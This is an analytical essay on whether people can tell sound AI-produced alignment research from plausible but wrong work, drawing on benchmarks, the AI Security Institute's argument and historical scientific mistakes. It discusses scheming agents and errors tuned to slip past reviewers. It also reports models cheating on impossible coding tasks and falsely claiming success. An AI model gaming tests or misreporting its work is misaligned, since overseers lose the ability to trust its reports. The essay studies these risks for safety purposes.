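A reader commenting on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. This is a good reason not to treat 53% as the limit of expert judgement, but it matters less for the question of how people will cope when AI systems produce proposals much faster than anyone can study them.

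### Rejecting unsound designs

A reader can sometimes recognise a poor research design without knowing the results, for instance because it has no suitable comparison group. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI models on 1,099 research designs, extracted without their results from papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Ho and colleagues compared the models' judgments with the reviewers' soundness scores. They kept only papers on which the reviewers largely agreed and left out those with middling scores.

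With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 74.0% of the unsound designs on average. Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a design unless it was clearly strong. The last column of the table shows what would happen if only 10% of proposals were sound.

| Instructions | Unsound designs approved | Sound designs approved | Share of approved designs that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0% | 91.8% | 12% |
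| Strict | 19.9% | 36.2% | 17% |

The stricter instructions mostly replaced false acceptances with false rejections. Approval from a typical model in this test would be almost useless as a filter, since it would raise the share of sound designs only from 10% to 12%. Some models did better than average. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-5.4 rejected 64.6% of the unsound designs and approved 74.6% of the sound ones, but under strict instructions it rejected every sound design. Claude Opus 4.6 did better under strict instructions, approving 27.8% of unsound designs and 66.4% of sound ones. Newer models have replaced both, so the exact percentages are out of date.

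The conference reviewers had seen complete papers, including the results, and might have called a design unsound because the experiment failed. To check this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the designs without seeing any results. The models still approved 64.8% of the designs these researchers judged unsound, so the reviewers' extra information doesn't fully explain the models' leniency. But only one researcher judged each design, so the check doesn't measure how reliable the human verdicts were.

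### Conceptual arguments

The measurement closest to judging conceptual alignment research comes from a collection of philosophical and strategic arguments begun by Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. Each entry pairs a text defending a position with one or more objections. Experts rate how good each objection is without having to decide whether the position is true. The topics include AI safety, ethics and decision theory.

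One text claims to derive the moral conclusion that Bertie ought to marry Madeline from two purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that he ought to marry her, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. A plausible but weak objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought", when it only reports what somebody believes. Three experts gave this objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better objection is that the second premise contains the moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts gave this objection between 0.95 and 1.

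To measure how closely experts agree, four to six people separately rated 52 objections and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. Each person's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13. After discussion, the difference fell to between 0.06 and 0.07. The ratings from GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed from that average by 0.17. Most of the large disagreements arose because raters had read the text or the objection differently, and only three remained after discussion. Raters could largely agree on an objection's strength even when they disagreed about its conclusion.

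This figure is more encouraging than the 53% in *TASTE*, but the two are hard to compare. Many objections in the collection are plainly bad, which makes agreement easier. The raters had also all talked to one another before giving their final ratings. Cooper and colleagues told them to change a rating only in response to an argument, but people can also argue each other into a mistake. The first ratings are better evidence because the raters made them without seeing anyone else's.

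By August 2026 the collection had grown to 1,461 objections. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two other tests to score AI models. One checks whether a model's opinions are consistent, for example whether it ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The other consists of decision theory questions that have correct answers. The objections count for 60% of the index and each of the other tests for 20%.

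As Epoch AI explains, a model's score on the objections is the correlation between its ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are themselves noisy, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85. The highest possible score on the whole index is then about

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and Emery Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start approaching the limit on the objections in about a year. But a model that reached the limit would only have learned to rate arguments as these experts do. Cooper rated nearly all the objections, and many have no other human rating, so the score depends heavily on one person's judgement.

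Rating a single objection is also much easier than judging a long theory whose faults nobody has pointed out. None of these studies measures how often experts accept a false theory in conceptual alignment research. Measuring that would require a set of theories known to be false, and there is usually no agreed way to establish that a conceptual theory is false. Researchers could instead insert errors into sound arguments and count how many experts miss them, much as Ho and colleagues inserted flaws into research designs to test AI models. That would give a lower limit on how often experts go wrong, if the inserted errors are easier to spot than the ones a theory's own author misses.

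## Whether the historical record applies to AI-produced alignment theory

No one has directly measured how often experts accept false conceptual theories, so the worry about AI-produced theory rests on argument and on comparison with the past. The most detailed argument comes from Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They wrote in May 2026 that developers could wrongly conclude that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to deceive them.

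### The AI Security Institute's argument

Bowkis and colleagues criticise a plan that works in steps. Today's AI agents help people study the next, more capable agent and estimate the probability that it is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is good enough, developers put the new agent to work, and it helps to assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agent is not scheming. They also set aside the case where the research simply fails, because people would then know that they had no solution. They worry about research that looks convincing but contains unnoticed errors.

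They expect such errors because the safety estimate depends on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People can judge some tasks reliably without clear criteria, such as whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can state exactly what makes it one. People have no similar record of judging what an experiment on a weak model implies about a much stronger one.

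One of these tasks is choosing what to measure. Developers cannot give a powerful system a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests or signals from inside the model, and judge how much these reveal about the behaviour that matters. The proxies are surrogate endpoints, like the extra heartbeats that cardiologists suppressed, except that the cardiologists could eventually check whether their treatment worked by counting deaths.

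Another such task is combining pieces of evidence that may share a fault. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent is not scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how AI models behave. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to

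1 / (1 + 3¹⁰) ≈ 0.002%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would be just as likely as a non-scheming one to produce all ten results. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it. Banks made a similar mistake before 2008 by using data from years when house prices only rose to estimate how likely mortgages were to default together.

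Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot. Developers train agents on human approval, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones people miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person would not, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model share the same blind spots. Agents produce more research than anyone can read closely, which makes hidden connections between results harder to trace. Finally, some solutions may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

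The first reason seems the strongest, because it explains why errors would be concentrated where reviewers are weakest. Strange mistakes could just as easily be obvious. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks as evidence that models already present failure as success. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. But the testers caught this behaviour because they knew the tasks were impossible, so the figures don't show how often reviewers would miss it.

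The last premise is that developers have no safe way to learn from a failed deployment, whereas in most fields later experiments or practical failures expose mistakes. Charlie Griffin, also at the institute, makes the same point in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), which calls some tasks "unsafe to verify". Researchers can find out whether a model writes better code by running the code, but it would be too dangerous to test whether a model would seize power by giving it a real chance to do so.

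Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is more hopeful. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he argues that models improve in small enough steps for researchers to adjust their safeguards. This works as long as failures appear early, while they are still harmless, and resemble the later ones. So far, they have often appeared early. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch because the models tend to state their intentions in their written reasoning, so the disagreement is about whether that will continue.

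### The ether as an example

Bowkis and colleagues use the example of the ether to argue that human judgement is unreliable on such tasks. They write that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the ether "despite the lack of supporting evidence" and abandoned it only because of Michelson and Morley's experiment and Einstein's theory.

The first claim is wrong. Experiments had confirmed two predictions of Fresnel's ether theory: the bright spot in a disc's shadow and the partial drag of light by moving water. Maxwell had also calculated the speed of light from electrical measurements. The second claim is too simple, since Michelson and Morley still believed in an ether after their experiment.

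The argument needs only the claims that reviewers sometimes miss serious errors on these tasks and that deployment is not a safe way to find them, so it does not depend on the ether example. The accurate history is also more worrying than the paper's version. Physicists had very good evidence and concluded too much from it, so a reviewer who insisted on successful predictions would have accepted the ether too. If they had believed in the ether without evidence, reviewers could avoid their mistake by asking for evidence.

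The heart drugs are a better example, because doctors relied on a measurement that did not show whether patients would live. But neither one case nor a dozen failures picked out afterwards can establish that judgement is "systematically" flawed. Bowkis and colleagues also concede that physics has generally progressed because repeated testing corrected its errors. Their argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that alignment researchers cannot rely on such correction.

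### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

How serious this problem is for alignment research depends on how people can check the research. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds on that basis. In "number-go-up" research, people only have to see whether a score improved. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and whether the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, they can check claims only by thinking and arguing about them.

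Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds. People have a good record in sciences with frequent experiments or formal methods, and a weaker one where these are scarce, as in parts of neuroscience and theoretical physics. Experiments on AI models are unusually easy to run, because researchers can examine a model's behaviour and internal workings and repeat tests at computer speed.

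Focal infection surgery is a reason to temper this optimism, because a feasible test protects people only if somebody runs it. AI researchers have less excuse than those surgeons for skipping a test, since they can train and compare two models that differ in only one respect without delaying a patient's treatment.

Carlsmith points out that people can judge conceptual research by how it was produced as well as by its content. A reader who cannot follow a textbook on string theory can still ask about the writers' reputations and who reviewed it. German chemists trusted Lavoisier partly for such reasons. This kind of evidence is harder to get for AI systems. A detailed alibi is convincing partly because few suspects could invent one, but a very capable AI system could do so easily.

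Conceptual disputes can also last a long time even when no one is trying to mislead. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, on his disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky said that people had spent ten years unable to work out which of the two men was right, though both were honest.

Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first and using it to improve how conceptual research is judged, which seems a sensible order. Automated researchers could, for example, test which kinds of AI assistance help people find deliberate mistakes in philosophical arguments.

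### Whether judging is easier than producing

The plan to automate alignment research assumes that people can judge a proposal without being able to produce it. Leike, then at OpenAI, defended this assumption in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). His examples range from puzzles whose solutions a computer can check quickly to smartphones, which buyers can compare without knowing how to build one. His research example is NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and four reviewers might spend 12 hours on it altogether. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them.

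That agreement is less impressive than it looks. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of its submissions, and two committees that each accepted a random quarter would agree

0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5%

of the time. Committees can also agree because they share the same mistaken preferences. Leike's more persuasive argument is that if judging were as hard as producing, human research would be in trouble too, because a person who solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone else.

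He also names exceptions. Nutritional supplements are often of poor quality because buyers cannot test them. Somebody who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden flaw in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this trick will miss it. Reviewers who cannot safely run a piece of code before approving it may find it easier to rewrite the code than to find what is wrong with it.

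John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the client's ignorance is the main obstacle. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven perpendicular red lines, some of them in green ink. Wentworth argues that a client who understands so little cannot choose a good expert or recognise bad work, and that repeated attempts don't help if the client cannot tell that the work has failed. He advises people to learn more about alignment themselves, and adds that even partial knowledge helps. A reviewer of the essay replied that understanding an idea is still easier than inventing it, so a client could gain something by moving slowly and checking each step.

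Wentworth had also argued that only a tiny fraction of all possible ten-page proposals that look good are good, so choosing a proposal only for its looks will almost always produce a bad one. Christiano replied that the same is true of proposals by people, who do not choose at random from everything that would sound convincing. He thought that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the review is short, but that good work soon becomes easier if well-informed critics have a long time to look for holes. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traced much of their wider disagreement to different views of how easy it is to check work.

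Both sides can be right, because evaluating a theory can be easier than producing it and still be hard. Chemists could read Cavendish's version of the phlogiston theory in a fraction of the time he needed to devise it, but neither they nor he knew of an experiment that would show whether it was true. Deciding which theories to accept requires attention to how often reviewers approve false ones, and comparing the effort of reviewing with the effort of producing a theory does not measure that.

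Leike agreed that people would eventually need help from other AI systems to tell good AI proposals from convincing bad ones. In a later post, *Alignment is not solved*, he reports that Claude now writes almost all of his team's research code, but adds that tasks such as judging which research is worth doing may become the bottleneck.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, has responded to the related worry that people who cannot do alignment research will train AI agents to produce plausible but empty imitations of it. He suggests grading agents on how well they improve their own beliefs, using questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loans affect university enrolment. Agents that learn good habits on these questions may keep them on questions that nobody can grade. To check, developers could withhold all alignment research after 2020 from the agents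 and see how much of it they rediscover.

Clymer asks only that the agents reach better conclusions than people would, and he accepts that the method fails if the agents are trying to please the graders. Critics replied that an agent trained to look careful will look careful whether or not it is, and that ranking agents by how careful they are requires expertise the graders lack. The withheld research would be useful evidence on questions that later experiments have settled, but five more years of research left most conceptual questions unsettled.

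### What changes when AI systems produce the theories

Past theorists also wanted to persuade their colleagues, but none of them could produce thousands of theories and keep those that reviewers liked best. Suppose reviewers approve only 5% of false theories. If they receive 100 false ones, the chance that they approve at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

People evaluating AI-produced alignment theories would have less time than earlier scientists did. Geologists took more than fifty years to accept that continents move, and the delay did no serious harm. A company deciding whether to release a model may have only weeks.

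The share of accepted theories that are true depends heavily on how often reviewers accept false ones. If 1% of proposed theories are true, and reviewers accept 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, about 15% of accepted theories are true. If more persuasive writing raises the acceptance rate for false theories to 50%, fewer than 2% of accepted theories are true.

| True theories accepted | False theories accepted | Share of accepted theories that are true, if 1% of proposals are true | The same, if 30% are true |
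|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 44% |
| 90% | 5% | 15% | 89% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 75% | 99% |

The last column matters because AI systems may become better at finding true theories as well as at persuading people. The last row shows an advantage that earlier scientists lacked. Leike has pointed out that rejecting good proposals does little harm if an AI system can easily produce more. Reviewers could therefore set a very strict standard and reject most of the true theories along with nearly all the false ones. But this works only if true theories score higher with reviewers than false ones. If training has taught the agents what reviewers like, the best-looking proposals may be false, and a stricter standard will not remove them.

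Reviewers also have AI critics, which earlier scientists lacked. These critics can read far more than a person can, and Leike reported in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that one early model helped people find 50% more flaws in a piece of writing. If human reviewers miss half of all false theories and an AI critic independently catches 80% of those, only 10% of false theories get through. If the critic shares the author's blind spots and catches none of them, half still get through. A critic built from the same model as the author deserves the least trust because it is the most likely to share those blind spots.

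A computer can check every step of a formal proof, which rules out mistakes in the steps themselves. This would not have caught Kelvin's mistake. His theorem about circulation in a perfect fluid is correct, but he wrongly supposed that atoms are made of such a fluid. Similarly, people would still have to judge whether the definitions in a proof about "agents" or "deception" describe real AI systems.

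Knowing about past failures helps less than one might hope. Warning people about hindsight bias does not reduce it, and the doctors who prescribed the heart drugs already knew about controlled trials. It is probably more useful to require a step that guards against each kind of failure, as drug regulators did when they required trials.

In an online discussion of the institute's paper, one reader objected that people will know AI research contains hidden errors and will trust it less. The problem would then be slow progress rather than false confidence, with millions of AI papers only as useful as thousands of human ones. This is a fair point about careful readers, but it assumes they discount the research by about the right amount, and a company racing its competitors has a reason to discount it too little.

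### Checks that the historical cases suggest

Each kind of persuasion that misled earlier experts suggests something to do before accepting an AI-produced theory:

| What persuaded people | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Elegant mathematics | Vortex atoms | Separate the theorems from the claim that they describe real AI systems, and judge that claim by itself |
| Correct predictions | The ether | Look for rival theories that make the same predictions |
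| Recoveries with no comparison group | Focal infection, lobotomy | Train matching models with and without the proposed method |
| An improved measurement | Heart drugs | Add unrelated measurements that the agents never saw |
| An explanation for every outcome | Psychoanalysis | Fix predictions in advance, and name the results that would end the theory |
| Shared interests or political pressure | Eugenics, Lysenkoism | Use reviewers who gain nothing from approval and risk nothing by refusing it |

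Comparison groups and new measurements suit empirical research but are little use for a theory about systems that nobody can build yet. The other checks can still help with such a theory. Someone who proposes a definition of deception, for instance, can say beforehand what sort of counterexample would make them withdraw it, which Freud's followers seldom did. AI systems could also make rival theories much easier to develop. Nineteenth-century physicists had few developed alternatives to the ether, but a reviewer could ask several different AI models to explain the facts a theory covers without using its main assumption. If they succeed, the facts are weak evidence for that assumption.

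Researchers can also test the reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, also with AI assistance, tries to find them. They also suggest giving non-experts problems that experts can already judge, to see which kinds of assistance bring the two groups' verdicts closer together. Both tests measure how often reviewers accept something false, which could not be estimated from the historical cases, but only for errors that someone already understands.

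No one yet has a good method for combining pieces of evidence when the connections between them are unknown. Engineers can diagram the assumptions that studies share, but only the ones they have noticed. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new papers, and scoring these by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People could then read everything that mattered. But a perfect score would mean only that the new papers let a reader predict the original conclusions, including any mistaken ones.

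There is also no known way to check whether there is a true alternative that neither people nor AI systems have thought of, or whether an argument too complicated for any human to follow is correct. In the second case, people would have to rely on how the agent performed on problems they could still judge. They could train it on easy problems, test it on harder ones and hope that it remained reliable on problems they couldn't judge. Physicists had similar grounds for trusting Newton's mechanics when Mercury's orbit didn't match its predictions, since the same theory had recently led them to Neptune.
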